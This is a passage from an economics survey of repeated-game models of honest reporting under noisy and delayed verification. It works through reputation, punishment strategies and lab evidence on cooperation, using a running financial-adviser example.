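Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, apply the theorem to a model of honest reporting in which companies decide whether to tell each other about breaches of their computer systems. In the simplest version, a company that discloses loses L and every other company gains G. With ten companies, all of them gain from full disclosure if G is more than a ninth of L, but each would rather keep its own breaches quiet. The companies cannot verify each other's reports, so a rating system assesses the reports, with some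 errors. Naghizadeh and Liu show that the theorem covers this case and that sufficiently patient companies can sustain full disclosure. Every company both sends and receives reports, and none leaves the group.

At a fixed level of patience, the amount of information matters, especially in large groups. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* shows that if signals reveal little enough about any one player, everyone behaves in each period almost as if there were no future. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) show that cooperation in large groups is impossible if the discount rate is large relative to the monitoring system's information capacity per member. A regulator who relies on one aggregate figure for hundreds of firms may therefore gain little from the folk theorem, even if the firms are fairly patient.

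Public strategies are also not always the best ones. Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, show that players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can sometimes use the same signals better if they also take their own past actions into account.

### A changing public and a standing overseer

Receivers who come and go cannot accept a loss today in return for a discount tomorrow. *Equilibrium Payoffs with Long-Run and Short-Run Players and Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) gives an example of a long-run player who can earn at most 2 a period from a series of short-run opponents if they see her past actions without error. If they sometimes misread her actions, her best payoff is below 2, however patient she is. If she faced one long-run opponent instead, the signals would satisfy the conditions of the folk theorem, so the errors would not reduce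 what patient players could achieve. *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1994) reports that, with short-run players, a long-run player's highest payoff is usually greater if others can observe what she actually did.

The loss shrinks as errors become rarer. In the 1989 example, the best payoff returns to 2 as the chance of a misreading falls to zero. In the reporting game with q = 0.4 and g = 0.5, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the honest reporter's payoff from 0.83 to 0.99.

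The formula with the permanent loss fits reporters who address a changing public, such as newspapers, stock analysts and forecasters with many casual readers. The folk theorem better describes a reporter who answers to one long-term overseer, such as a bank reporting to its supervisor or a contractor reporting to the ministry that always hires it.

But an overseer who stays also needs a way to gain when the reporter loses. The politician in Kivinen and Kuzmics's model has none, but a ministry can demand free repairs or a lower price from its contractor. Such penalties should also be more credible, since the ministry has no reason to waive penalties that benefit it. However, if the ministry's staff change every two years and care only about their own term, it may behave more like a series of short-run players.

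Competition between long-lived reporters can reduce the loss even when the public changes. Suppose two honest advisers share the market, and clients switch to the other adviser when one is flagged. The flagged adviser loses income, but her rival gains it and clients still get advice. Fudenberg and Levine's characterisation of games in which each long-run player has her own independent signal allows this outcome for patient advisers. In the example, neither adviser can average more than 0.83, but together they can earn close to 1, the value of the whole market.

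### When nobody knows exactly how patient the reporter is

The best equilibrium in the reporting game leaves the adviser indifferent between honesty and lying, so clients must choose π to suit her δ. If they choose it for a δ of 0.95 and hers is 0.94, she lies. If hers is 0.99, she is honest but earns only 0.49 on average, because clients drop her far more often than they need to.

In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) ask which equilibria still hold when players know only that everyone is patient enough. They define a *Blackwell equilibrium* as a set of strategies that remains optimal at every discount factor above some level. Some equilibrium constructions in the literature don't meet this definition, and more fail as monitoring gets worse.

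In one example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma see a public signal that is either good or bad. The probability of a good signal is 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.8 if one defects and 0.1 if both do. Since the signal does not show who defected, any punishment has to fall on both players. Very patient players who do not randomise can average at most 2 a period between them, which is less than full efficiency. Randomising can raise this to about 2.08. If one player sometimes defects, the other's defections become easier to detect, because a second defection lowers the chance of a good signal from 0.8 to 0.1, rather than from 0.9 to 0.8.

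A player randomises only if both actions are equally attractive, which requires future rewards set to match the exact discount factor. The extra 0.08 therefore disappears if players do not know the discount factor. Cavounidis and colleagues study games with imperfect public signals and no shared randomising device, such as a public lottery. They prove that in almost all such games, players who do not know the discount factor must, after any history, either choose definite actions or play an equilibrium of the one-period game. A folk theorem still holds, but it covers fewer payoffs and requires pairwise full rank for every combination of definite actions, along with a further technical condition.

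The problem is worse when the signals are private. If each player sees only their own signal, with errors independent of the other players', the only Blackwell equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is permanent defection. This is some reason to publish the results of checks rather than leave each receiver to form a private opinion.

The reporting game itself passes the test if clients use a simple suspension. With p = 0.1, q = 0.4 and g = 0.5, the adviser stays honest at every δ above about 0.81 if clients ignore her for three quarters after each flag. Her average payoff is 0.83 at that δ and falls towards 0.77 as δ approaches 1. Clients' not knowing her patience therefore lowers her payoff by at most about 0.06 a quarter, which seems modest.

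They still need to know the error rates. If 20 percent of honest forecasts were flagged instead of 10 percent, a suspension of three quarters would not deter her at any δ, and it would have to last more than five quarters. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, prove a folk theorem for players who are unsure both of the payoffs and of how signals depend on actions. Their theorem also requires conditions on what the signals can reveal, and those conditions must allow for the players' uncertainty about the signals.

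## When delay and noise act together

Many checks are both late and unreliable. If the adviser forecasts sales three years ahead, her clients wait three years and can then judge her honesty only by the sales figures, which also depend on luck. When checks miss some lies but never flag an honest report as a lie, delay makes lying even harder to deter. When checks also flag some honest reports as lies, delay can leave an honest reporter better off, but only if she is very patient.

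### Late checks that miss lies

This case again assumes p = 0, so honest forecasts are never flagged. Clients learn the result of each check L quarters late, each lie has an independent chance q of being flagged, and the first flag permanently ends their trust. Once the adviser has told one lie, that lie may end her career before the next one is checked, so the next one adds less risk than the first. If lying benefits her at all, she therefore does best to lie in every report until clients catch her.

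She collects v + g for L + 1 quarters for certain. After that, one old lie comes up for checking each quarter, and she survives each check with probability 1 − q. Her expected total is

(v + g) · [(1 − δ^(L+1))/(1 − δ) + δ^(L+1)(1 − q)/(1 − δ(1 − q))].

Permanent honesty, worth v/(1 − δ), is at least as good if

δ^(L+1) · q/(1 − δ(1 − q)) ≥ g/(g + v).

The left-hand side is the average weight she puts today on the first payment she would lose. The factor δ^(L+1) accounts for the wait until the first check, and the fraction accounts for the further wait if the first checks miss the lie. Setting q = 1 gives the earlier condition for a pure lag, and setting L = 0 gives the one for missed lies.

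| Detection probability q | Least δ with no lag | Least δ with L = 4 | Least δ with L = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.871 | 0.944 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.948 |
| 0.25 | 0.800 | 0.912 | 0.954 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.944 | 0.965 |

All entries are for g = v. If clients catch half of all lies and learn the results four quarters late, the threshold is 0.89, compared with 0.67 without the lag. For three-year forecasts, where L is 11, the adviser's δ of 0.95 is just enough to keep her honest at q = 0.5 but not at q = 0.25.

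The effects of delay and noise add rather than multiply. A reporter who lies until clients catch her tells L + 1/q lies on average. Cutting q from 1 to 0.5 adds one lie to this average, whatever the lag. That doubles the average if L is 0 but only raises it from five to six if L is 4. So once the lag is long, making checks more thorough does much less for honesty than making them faster.

This depends on each lie having its own chance of discovery. Suppose instead that clients can expose either all her lies or none of them, and she thinks the first has probability q. The condition for honesty becomes q·δ^(L+1) ≥ g/(g + v). With g = v and q = 0.5, no δ below 1 satisfies it, even without a lag. A reporter who suspects that nobody will ever be able to check her kind of claim is therefore much harder to deter than one who expects some of her lies to go undetected.

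### How delay can help an honest reporter

In the earlier example, the check flags 40 percent of false forecasts and 10 percent of honest ones, the fee is $10,000, and the bribe is $5,000. When clients saw each result before the next forecast, every flag had to cost the adviser about $16,700 to outweigh the bribe, and false alarms cost her an average of $1,670 a quarter.

Now suppose that the company publishes its figures for two quarters together, every six months, and clients punish the adviser only if both forecasts are flagged. This happens to an honest adviser in 1 percent of half-years. If she lies once, the chance rises to 4 percent. To deter a single lie, the penalty must therefore be $5,000/0.03, or about $166,700. That is ten times the old penalty, but an honest adviser pays it so rarely that it costs her an average of only $1,670 per half-year, or about $830 a quarter. The same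 penalty also deters two lies, which would bring her $10,000 but cost her $25,000 on average.

One threat now keeps her honest in two quarters, but only because she writes the second forecast without knowing how the first turned out. If she knew that the first had come true, she could no longer get two flags in that half-year, so she could lie in the second quarter without risk. Clients who saw the figures every quarter could not get the same benefit by agreeing to review her twice a year, because she would see the figures too.

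*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) distinguishes three changes: a lower interest rate, a shorter period over which players must stick to an action, and a shorter lag before accumulated information comes out. The three are equivalent if monitoring is perfect. If monitoring is imperfect, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but the other two changes make it harder whenever the interest rate is small.

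The adviser's case shows why. Suppose she had to decide for half a year at a time whether to be honest, and the figures were published only at the end. Lying would mean two lies, which would raise the chance of a double flag from 1 to 16 percent. A penalty of $66,700 for a double flag would be enough to outweigh the $10,000 in bribes, and would cost an honest adviser only about $330 a quarter on average. If she can reconsider each quarter, clients must also deter a single lie, which is less likely to produce a double flag. That requires a larger penalty, and the cost rises to $830. If the figures are also published every quarter, the cost goes back up to $1,670. These calculations assume a very patient adviser, who ignores discounting within the half-year.

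Lower costs from false alarms can also make trust possible where it otherwise was not. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.4, honest reporting was impossible at any δ if clients saw each result immediately. With half-yearly figures, a patient enough adviser can be honest and earn an average of a quarter of her fee.

If p = 0, by contrast, an honest reporter loses nothing to false alarms, so delay cannot reduce her losses. *Dynamic Games with Information Lag* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2010) reports more generally that a lag often improves efficiency under imperfect monitoring but never under perfect monitoring.

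### How much patience the gain requires

A penalty cannot exceed the future income that clients can take away, which limits how long they can usefully wait. The table extends the example to longer intervals, where clients punish the adviser only if every forecast in a release is flagged.

| Figures come out every | Best average payoff, as a share of the fee | Least δ per quarter | Same threshold as a yearly discount rate |
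|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 0.83 | 0.67 | about 400% |
| 2 quarters | 0.92 | 0.95 | 23% |
| 3 quarters | 0.94 | 0.994 | 2.3% |
| 4 quarters | 0.96 | 0.9994 | 0.2% |

The discount rate here includes the adviser's chance of leaving. With annual figures, an honest adviser draws four flags in one year out of 10,000, and the penalty must be about $16.7 million. Someone who earns $40,000 a year has that much to lose only if she barely discounts the future and is almost certain never to leave. Most of the benefit comes from the first step, moving from quarterly to half-yearly figures, which is also the only step that looks attainable for an ordinary career.

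### Fixed and unpredictable lags

Figures that arrive in batches are a special case. More often, each result arrives after its own lag, so that clients learn about spring while the adviser is already writing her summer or autumn forecast. Obara and Bhaskar analyse this case in a draft of October 2019, for one long-run firm that faces a series of short-run customers. For a sufficiently patient reporter, and with v = 1, they find that the best average payoff is

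V = 1 − [1/(1 + E)] · g/(q/p − 1),

where E is the expected discounted number of periods that pass before the first result arrives, counting from a fresh start. Apart from the factor 1/(1 + E), this is the formula for immediate checks. With a fixed lag of L periods, E is δ + δ² + … + δ^L, which is close to L when δ is close to 1, so the loss from false alarms shrinks to about 1/(L + 1) of what it was.

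In the example, the loss is 0.17 without a lag, which leaves the adviser a payoff of 0.83. A fixed lag of one quarter halves the loss and raises her payoff to 0.92, the same as with half-yearly figures. In both cases she writes two forecasts before she learns anything about either.

To get the formula for a lag of one, Obara and Bhaskar treat the first two periods as a unit. Let Δ be the fall in the reporter's later average payoff if her first report draws a flag. Then

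V = (1 − δ²) + δ²(V − pΔ),

and a lie in the first period is just not worth telling if (1 − δ)g = δ²(q − p)Δ. Eliminating Δ gives the formula with E = δ. This calculation simply ignores the temptation to lie in the second period. The remaining task is to find a strategy for the clients that removes this temptation at no extra cost.

The clients' simplest strategy for a fixed lag combines threads with blocks. With a lag of one quarter, clients group her forecasts into blocks of two and put alternate blocks into separate threads. By the time a thread resumes, they know both results of its previous block. They keep believing her in that thread if at least one of the two forecasts passed. If both were flagged, then with some probability they stop believing her in that thread. Each new block gives her the same incentives as the last, and within a block she doesn't know how she is doing.

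The patience this requires rises steeply with the lag. In the example, the minimum δ is 0.67 with no lag, about 0.975 with a lag of one quarter and about 0.997 with a lag of two. The adviser's δ of 0.95 is therefore too low at a lag of one. Her clients could then also punish some single flags, and one such rule gives her an average of about 0.85, barely better than 0.83. Ordinary threads, with one forecast at a time, would still give her 0.83 for lags of up to six quarters. With a lag of seven, her δ is too low for that strategy as well.

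Unpredictable lags are less useful than fixed ones. Suppose that each result arrives either at once or two quarters late, with equal chances. The average lag is still one quarter, but the patient adviser's payoff is 0.90 instead of 0.92. Her first news arrives at once 50% of the time, after one quarter 25% of the time (when the second forecast's result arrives before the first's), and after two quarters the remaining 25%. The average wait for any news is therefore only 0.75 quarters. Once some news is out, she can revise her estimate of whether clients are about to punish her, so a single threat no longer covers her next forecasts and clients need a new one.

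Obara and Bhaskar state this as a general result. For patient reporters, spreading out the lags around the same average cannot raise the best payoff, and making every lag longer cannot lower it. The draft proves that their strategies reach the formula's payoff when the longest lag is finite, but omits the formal proofs that no equilibrium does better and that spread-out lags do worse. It also considers only equilibria in which players do not randomise over their actions, although clients can still punish at random. The numerical examples are easy to check by hand, so the mechanism seems sound, but the general ranking of lags is less certain.

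### A limit that holds for any timing

Sugaya and Wolitzky derive a bound that applies however players receive the signals. They imagine a neutral mediator who sees all the signals and privately recommends an action to each player, while the players see nothing. Any equilibrium of the original game is still possible in this "blind" game. A mediator could also hold results back for as long as a lag would, so the bound covers late results too. For any equilibrium and any way a player might deviate,

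deviation gain ≤ √[(δ/(1 − δ)) · χ² · Var].

The *deviation gain* is the player's average immediate gain per period from the deviation. χ² measures how easy the deviation is to detect. The deviation changes each possible signal's probability by some fraction of its probability without the deviation, and χ² is the average square of this fraction. Var is the variance of the player's payoff from period to period. All three are averages over the whole game that give period t the weight (1 − δ)δ^(t−1).

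For a check with only two outcomes, the χ² of a lie is (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), which happens to be exactly 1 in the example. Suppose that clients believe the adviser, and she is honest, for a share x of the time, and that they ignore her otherwise. With v = 1, her average gain from always lying is gx, its average detectability is xχ², and the variance of her payoff is x(1 − x). Putting these into the bound gives

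1 − x ≥ g²(1 − δ)/(δχ²).

At δ = 0.95, clients must ignore the adviser at least 1.3 percent of the time, so no arrangement of lags can give her an average above about 0.987. If the false-alarm probability rises to 0.3, χ² falls to 0.048 and the upper bound on her average to about 0.72. The bound holds for any player who responds optimally to the others, so it applies to the adviser even though her clients change over time.

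At this δ, the strategies above give her at most about 0.92, reached with half-yearly figures, which is well below the ceiling of 0.987. The bound does not show how much of that gap better timing could close. It is more useful when evidence is weak. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that if χ² is small enough relative to 1 − δ, players behave almost as if there were no future, however the signals are withheld or released. When p is close to zero, χ² becomes very large and the bound constrains little.

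In a later paper, *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) ask how much anyone gains by hiding performance results from the people under review. They compare public signals with signals that only a mediator sees. One way to use hidden signals is a *review strategy*, which pools results over many periods and imposes a penalty only if the number of good ones falls below a cutoff. Pooling makes the evidence more precise but requires larger penalties. Larger penalties leave less room to transfer value from one player to another, so more value is lost. For patient players who can make such transfers, the two effects nearly cancel, and hiding the results gains them little.

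The gain is large where players cannot shift value between them. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the partnerships that Pearce and colleagues studied as an example. The adviser and her short-run clients cannot shift value between them either.

### Whether real audiences could follow the strategies

The harm from delay only requires receivers to stop listening after the first proven lie, while the benefit requires much more of both receivers and the reporter.

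First, the adviser must not find out how her forecasts are doing before her clients do. In Obara and Bhaskar's model, nobody sees a result until it becomes public. But an adviser who follows a company closely will often know how its sales are going months before the figures are published. If she can tell that her spring forecast has come true, the threat of punishment for two flags no longer deters her in summer. The gain from delay is therefore least likely for well-informed advisers, whose advice clients most want.

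With half-yearly figures, clients must also overlook every half-year in which an adviser draws exactly one flag, which happens to an honest adviser 18 percent of the time. They must then withdraw a large amount of business together on the rare occasion when she draws two. Newspaper readers or small investors seem unlikely to do this without someone to coordinate them.

The adviser's clients also need to remember which results belong together. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 13*, points out that most reputation models let players observe the entire history of actions or signals, whereas people in practice have limited information and forget events from long ago. *Restricted Feedback in Long Term Relationships* studies players who respond only to summary statistics of past play, as buyers in online markets may do. An average rating would not be enough for the clients, because it does not distinguish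 two flags in the same half-year from two flags a year apart.

A single overseer could meet these conditions more easily. A ministry that employs forecasters could score their work privately, tell them nothing for six months and then act only on a clear pattern of failure. But a permanent employer can also adjust pay, which transfers value instead of destroying it. Sugaya and Wolitzky's later result suggests that such an employer gains little from withholding feedback if everyone is patient. A scattered public has more to gain from delay but is much less able to organise the response needed to benefit from it.

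## What receivers can learn about a reporter from noisy checks

So far, the adviser's clients have known that she was honest and have punished flags only to keep her honest. Real clients are rarely that sure. Suppose instead that they don't know whether she is an honest type, who always reports what she knows, or an opportunist, who lies whenever lying benefits her. A flag then lowers their opinion of her. If they stop listening, they do so because they no longer believe her, so they don't need to agree on a punishment beforehand.

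### When one lie exposes the reporter

In Sobel's model, receivers can check each report exactly. Suppose clients think there is an 80 percent chance that their adviser is honest, and that an opportunist would lie in half of all quarters. Out of 100 such advisers, the 80 honest ones always forecast correctly, and 10 of the 20 opportunists do so this quarter. After one correct forecast, the probability that the adviser is honest is 80/90, or 89 percent. After five in a row, the probability is above 99 percent. A wrong forecast reduces it to zero, because only an opportunist could have made that forecast.

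An opportunist can exploit her credibility only once, so she has reason to save it for a large bribe. Sobel argues that people can show that they are reliable only through what they do, and that this helps explain long-term arrangements without binding contracts.

### When honest reporters also make mistakes

*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to people whose private information is unreliable, such as company insiders whose announcements move share prices. Even an honest insider is sometimes wrong, so a false announcement may be a mistake.

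Suppose the adviser's own information misleads her in 20 percent of quarters. An honest forecast is then wrong 20 percent of the time, and a lie, which states the opposite of what she believes, is wrong 80 percent of the time. An opportunist who lies in half of all quarters is still wrong half the time, as before. Out of 100 advisers, the 80 honest ones now make 16 wrong forecasts and the 20 opportunists make 10. The probability that an adviser is honest after one wrong forecast is therefore 16/26, or 62 percent. When honest advisers were never wrong, one wrong forecast reduced this probability to zero.

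She can also recover from a wrong forecast. Each wrong forecast multiplies the odds that she is honest by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and each correct one multiplies them by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so two correct forecasts make up for a wrong one. Because the odds can become very small but never reach zero, opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out, as Benabou and Laroque find.

An opportunist is even harder to detect if she lies rarely. The table shows roughly how long it takes for clients' belief that she is honest to fall from 80 percent to 50 percent. The estimates use the average change in the log odds and assume that clients know how often an opportunist lies.

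| Share of quarters in which an opportunist lies | Share of her forecasts that are wrong | Quarters until clients reach 50 percent | Lies she tells in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6 | 3 |
| 10% | 26% | 132 | 13 |
| 5% | 23% | 511 | 26 |

If checks were exact and honest advisers never erred, clients would identify a dishonest adviser at her first lie, however rarely she lied. With noise, halving the frequency of her lies roughly quadruples the time clients need to identify her, so she can tell about twice as many lies before they do. An impatient adviser gains less from this because the bribes come later. If she makes quarterly forecasts and lies in one out of ten, clients need 33 years of results to become seriously suspicious. If she makes only one forecast a year and lies at the same rate, they need 132 years. Any delay in verification adds to these times. Honest errors by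 an accountant or a language model likewise make their lies harder to detect.

Benabou and Laroque conclude that when truthfulness is hard to verify, regulators may have to restrict insiders' trading. Such a rule reduces the gain from lying, g, so honest reporting depends less on investors detecting lies.

### How much a patient reporter can secure

Uncertainty about types can also help a reporter who wants people to believe her. When clients knew that the adviser was an opportunist, false alarms kept her average payoff at or below 0.83, however patient she was. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, derive lower and upper bounds on a long-run player's payoff in any Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. As δ approaches 1, both bounds generally converge to the player's *Stackelberg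 payoff*, the most she could earn by publicly committing to a strategy. This result requires that enough observed outcomes would statistically reveal her strategy.

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) gives an example in which a long-run player earns 2 a period if short-run players trust her and she behaves well, 3 if they trust her and she cheats, and 1 if she cheats and they expect it. With the earlier example's false-alarm rate of 10 percent and detection rate of 40 percent, a patient player whose motives everyone knows can average at most 1.67. If there is any chance that she is a type who always behaves well, a sufficiently patient player averages close to 2 or more in every equilibrium.

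The adviser's case shows where the lower bound comes from. Suppose clients think only 1 percent of advisers are honest, and they ignore a forecast if it is more likely to be a lie than not. Whenever they ignore her, they must expect an opportunist to lie, and so be wrong, more than half the time. If she reports honestly anyway, 80 percent of her forecasts are correct, which is strong evidence that she is honest. After roughly 24 quarters of this, clients think she is more likely to be honest than not, and they start to listen. Any adviser can build this record by reporting honestly, so no equilibrium can give her much less than she would get by doing so.

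The number of quarters does not depend on the adviser's patience, but the share of her career's value that falls in them does. The first 24 quarters account for about 2 percent of that value if her δ is 0.999, 21 percent if it is 0.99 and 71 percent if it is 0.95. The guarantee is therefore worth little to an adviser with a δ of 0.95, unless clients start out with a much better opinion of her.

### Why such reputations fade

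Cripps and colleagues prove that an opportunist cannot keep a reputation for honesty forever under noisy monitoring. In any Nash equilibrium, if the player is not the committed type, the probability that short-run players assign to that type eventually falls to zero. The theorem assumes that every signal can follow every action, that enough signals would reveal any fixed way of behaving, and that the committed type's behaviour would not be an equilibrium if the game were played only once. Honest reporting by an adviser who is offered a bribe meets the last condition, because she would have a reason to lie if clients believed her.

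The argument is simplest if everyone's behaviour depends only on the adviser's current reputation. Suppose an opportunist were certain to be honest this quarter. Clients would then expect the same results from both types, so even a wrong forecast would not change their opinion of her. Since she would lose nothing by lying, she would lie. In equilibrium she must therefore lie at least sometimes, which makes her results slightly worse than an honest adviser's, and clients gradually learn which type she is. Cripps and colleagues extend the conclusion to strategies that depend on the whole history.

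Each lie may barely damage a reporter's reputation. If clients are 99.9 percent sure that she is honest and think an opportunist would lie half the time, one wrong forecast lowers their confidence to 99.75 percent. But these small losses add up. With perfect monitoring, by contrast, a reputation can last forever, because the first lie would reveal that she is an opportunist and clients could respond by never trusting her again.

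Despite appearances, this result is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's because the two concern different limits. Fudenberg and Levine fix the initial probability that the player is committed and then make her patient enough, whereas Cripps and colleagues fix her patience and let time pass. As the probability falls, she needs more patience to rebuild her reputation, and eventually more than she has. Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee still holds because it concerns her payoff as she values it at the start. With a δ of 0.99, everything after the first 500 quarters makes up only 0.7 percent of that value, so a collapse in her reputation after that point hardly affects it, though it matters much more to the clients who arrive later.

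A reporter can stay honest even after her reputation has disappeared. Cripps and colleagues show that play eventually approaches an equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows her type. In the reporting game, those equilibria include one in which nobody listens to her and one in which the threat of losing trust keeps her honest and she averages 0.83. Observers therefore cannot infer from the theory of types alone that a long-established reporter is still honest.

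Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations can last only if new uncertainty about types keeps arising. For example, if an advisory firm sometimes changes hands without its clients noticing, the clients can never be certain that the present owner is an opportunist, and a new owner always has some reason to show that she isn't.

### Honest reporters who worry about how they look

In the models discussed so far, the honest type tells the truth automatically. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg and colleagues let an honest firm choose which promises to make, as long as it keeps them. Customers see whether the firm kept its past promises, but they don't see its costs.

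A reputation for honesty can be worth more to a firm than a reputation for always acting the same way. Suppose that when customers trust a firm, it earns 1 from good work if its costs are low and loses 1 if they are high, and that costs are low 70 percent of the time. The firm averages 0.4 per period if it has to do good work every time to keep its reputation, but 0.7 if customers believe its promises, because it can then offer good work only when costs are low.

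Customers may distrust attractive promises unless they think the firm sometimes has no choice of action. If the firm has to do good work in 1 percent of periods and poor work in another 1 percent, and is patient enough, its payoff is at least about 0.67 in every equilibrium. Customers' record of kept promises can also contain errors, as long as it still helps them tell kept promises from broken ones.

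A related result applies to sellers who describe the quality of a finished product. If quality depends partly on luck, a patient seller who may be honest can secure the payoff from its best commitment in every equilibrium. If quality reveals effort exactly, the seller gets less in some equilibria. Luck helps because even an honest seller then sometimes reports each level of quality, so no report can ruin the seller's credibility.

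Morris (2001) shows in *Political Correctness* that concern for reputation can also make a well-meaning adviser lie. His adviser wants the same outcome as the person she advises, but that person suspects she may be biased towards one decision. Honestly recommending that decision would make her look biased, so she may recommend the other one to protect her future influence. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. Similarly, if clients suspect our adviser of taking bribes to forecast good sales, she might forecast poor sales even when she expects good ones, and she would have more reason to do so if future trust were worth more to her.

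### Reporters who dislike lying

*Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) assumes that each receiver sees all past messages and what the truth was each time. Receivers are unsure only about how much the sender dislikes lying. Even when receivers have this perfect record, a sender may be able to mislead them many times.

In the adviser's version of the model, suppose clients gain 1 by buying a share in good quarters, which occur 30 percent of the time, and lose 1 by buying in bad ones. The adviser earns 1 whenever they buy but suffers a psychological penalty if she lies. If she is always honest, they buy 30 percent of the time and she earns 0.30 on average. If she could commit to a policy, she would recommend buying in every good quarter and in three out of seven bad ones. Her recommendations would then be right half the time, just often enough for clients to follow them.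 Clients would buy 60 percent of the time but gain nothing on average.

Without such a commitment, she cannot average more than 0.30 if clients know how much she dislikes lying. If they think her dislike of lying may be as high as 0.5, a very patient adviser who doesn't mind lying at all can earn up to about 0.49. As the highest level of dislike they consider possible approaches 1, her best payoff approaches the full 0.60.

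In the equilibria that Pei constructs, even the most scrupulous type sometimes lies, so a lie does not prove that the adviser is a less scrupulous type, and she can rebuild her reputation after exploiting it. In Benabou and Laroque's model, an opportunist's lies can instead pass for honest mistakes.

This cover can shrink if clients think the adviser may be *ethical*, meaning that she would lose more than she gained by lying. If they also think an even stricter ethical type is possible, a moderately ethical adviser could imitate that type, which guarantees her a better payoff and limits how often she lies in equilibrium. An unscrupulous adviser then has fewer chances to lie without standing out, so her best payoff can fall. These results give the most a patient adviser can earn in equilibrium, and clients may well do better in other equilibria.

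### Scores that leave out undetected lies

Many receivers never see the full record and rely on a score instead. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, study a seller of refurbished phones who knows each phone's condition, while buyers see only the description and a public score for honesty. The score rises when the seller admits that a phone is bad, falls when somebody detects a lie about a bad phone, and stays the same when a lie goes undetected.

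Let u be the share of bad phones that the seller describes as good, and γ the share of those lies that somebody detects. The score then settles at

(1 − u) / (1 − u + γu).

With u = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the seller admits the fault in 50 of every 100 bad phones and lies about the other 50, but only 10 of those lies enter the record. The score is therefore 50/60, or 0.83, although the true honesty rate is 0.5. At this γ, the gap between the score and the true rate is widest when the seller lies about 69 percent of bad phones. The score is then 0.69 and the true rate is 0.31. The proportion of good phones affects how quickly the score moves but not the value it settles at.

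Arcaklioglu and Eksin compare buyers who take the score at face value with buyers who know γ and correct for the lies missing from it. They ask whether a seller can gain by managing the score, for example by building it up with honest descriptions and then exploiting it. In the limit where the score adjusts slowly, no policy earns more than holding the score at the best single level. In their simulations, however, building the score up and running it down again can raise the seller's profit when demand is seasonal.

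If buyers correct the score for undetected lies, the seller gains nothing in this limit by managing it, and can do no better than to be always honest or always deceptive. In the main numerical example, where 30 percent of phones are good and γ is 0.3, the seller makes a sale in 42 percent of periods if buyers take the score at face value, but only 30 percent if they correct it. The difference comes entirely from undetected lies and disappears if γ is 1.

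Once the score is corrected, the seller does best by being honest if buyers lose more from a bad phone than they gain from a good one, but if they lose less, they will take a chance on any phone often enough that the seller does best by always lying.

These buyers follow fixed rules. Arcaklioglu and Eksin do not claim that taking the score at face value is an equilibrium. The buyers who correct the score do so by inferring the constant rate of lying that would keep it at its current level. The results therefore show how much a seller can gain from a naive audience, whereas Fudenberg and Levine's bounds apply to receivers who respond optimally to the seller's strategy.

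To make the correction, buyers also need to know what share of lies goes undetected, and they cannot learn this from the score. If they see a score of 0.83 and believe that γ is 0.4 when it is 0.2, they infer that the seller lies about one in three bad phones instead of one in two.

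## Experiments with people on noisy and delayed monitoring

In the models so far, receivers punish bad results just harshly enough to deter lying. Economists test whether people behave this way by paying volunteers, usually students, to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating corresponds to honest reporting and defecting to lying. After each round, a random draw decides whether the same two players continue, so the chance of continuing serves as δ.

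These experiments match the reporting game only loosely. Both players have a reason to cheat, whereas in the reporting game only the adviser does, and in most of the experiments nobody makes a claim that someone else must decide whether to believe. Players usually know the error rates, which real clients have to guess. They earn perhaps $15 to $50 in a session of under two hours, and delays last seconds or minutes. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people respond to unreliable information than of how much a professional would give up to protect her reputation.

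### Giving the benefit of the doubt

For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) recruited 384 people at Harvard to play a game with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner between 3 and 8 points, depending on the treatment. In most treatments, the computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one, much as the adviser's clients see the sales figures but not what she knew.

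When cooperation gave the partner only 3 points, the only equilibrium was for both players to defect every time, yet players cooperated 32 percent of the time. With larger benefits, which made cooperative equilibria possible, they cooperated 49 to 61 percent of the time. Cooperation rose, as predicted, but without the sharp jump that the theory's thresholds suggest.

To isolate the effect of noise, Fudenberg and colleagues repeated the treatment with the 8-point benefit at lower error rates. The table compares the results with what would happen if both players began by cooperating and stopped for good at the first defection, whether deliberate or accidental.

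| Error rate | Cooperation observed | Cooperation under the strict rule | Share who still cooperated after a partner's first defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 100% | 42% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 54% | 77% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 38% | 66% |

An error rate of 1/16 did not measurably reduce cooperation, although it would have cut cooperation almost in half if players had followed the strict rule. Players became more lenient when errors were possible, and many explained afterwards that they had attributed a partner's first defection to chance. At an error rate of 1/8, cooperation fell, and an estimated 23 percent of players always defected, compared with 7 percent when there were no errors.

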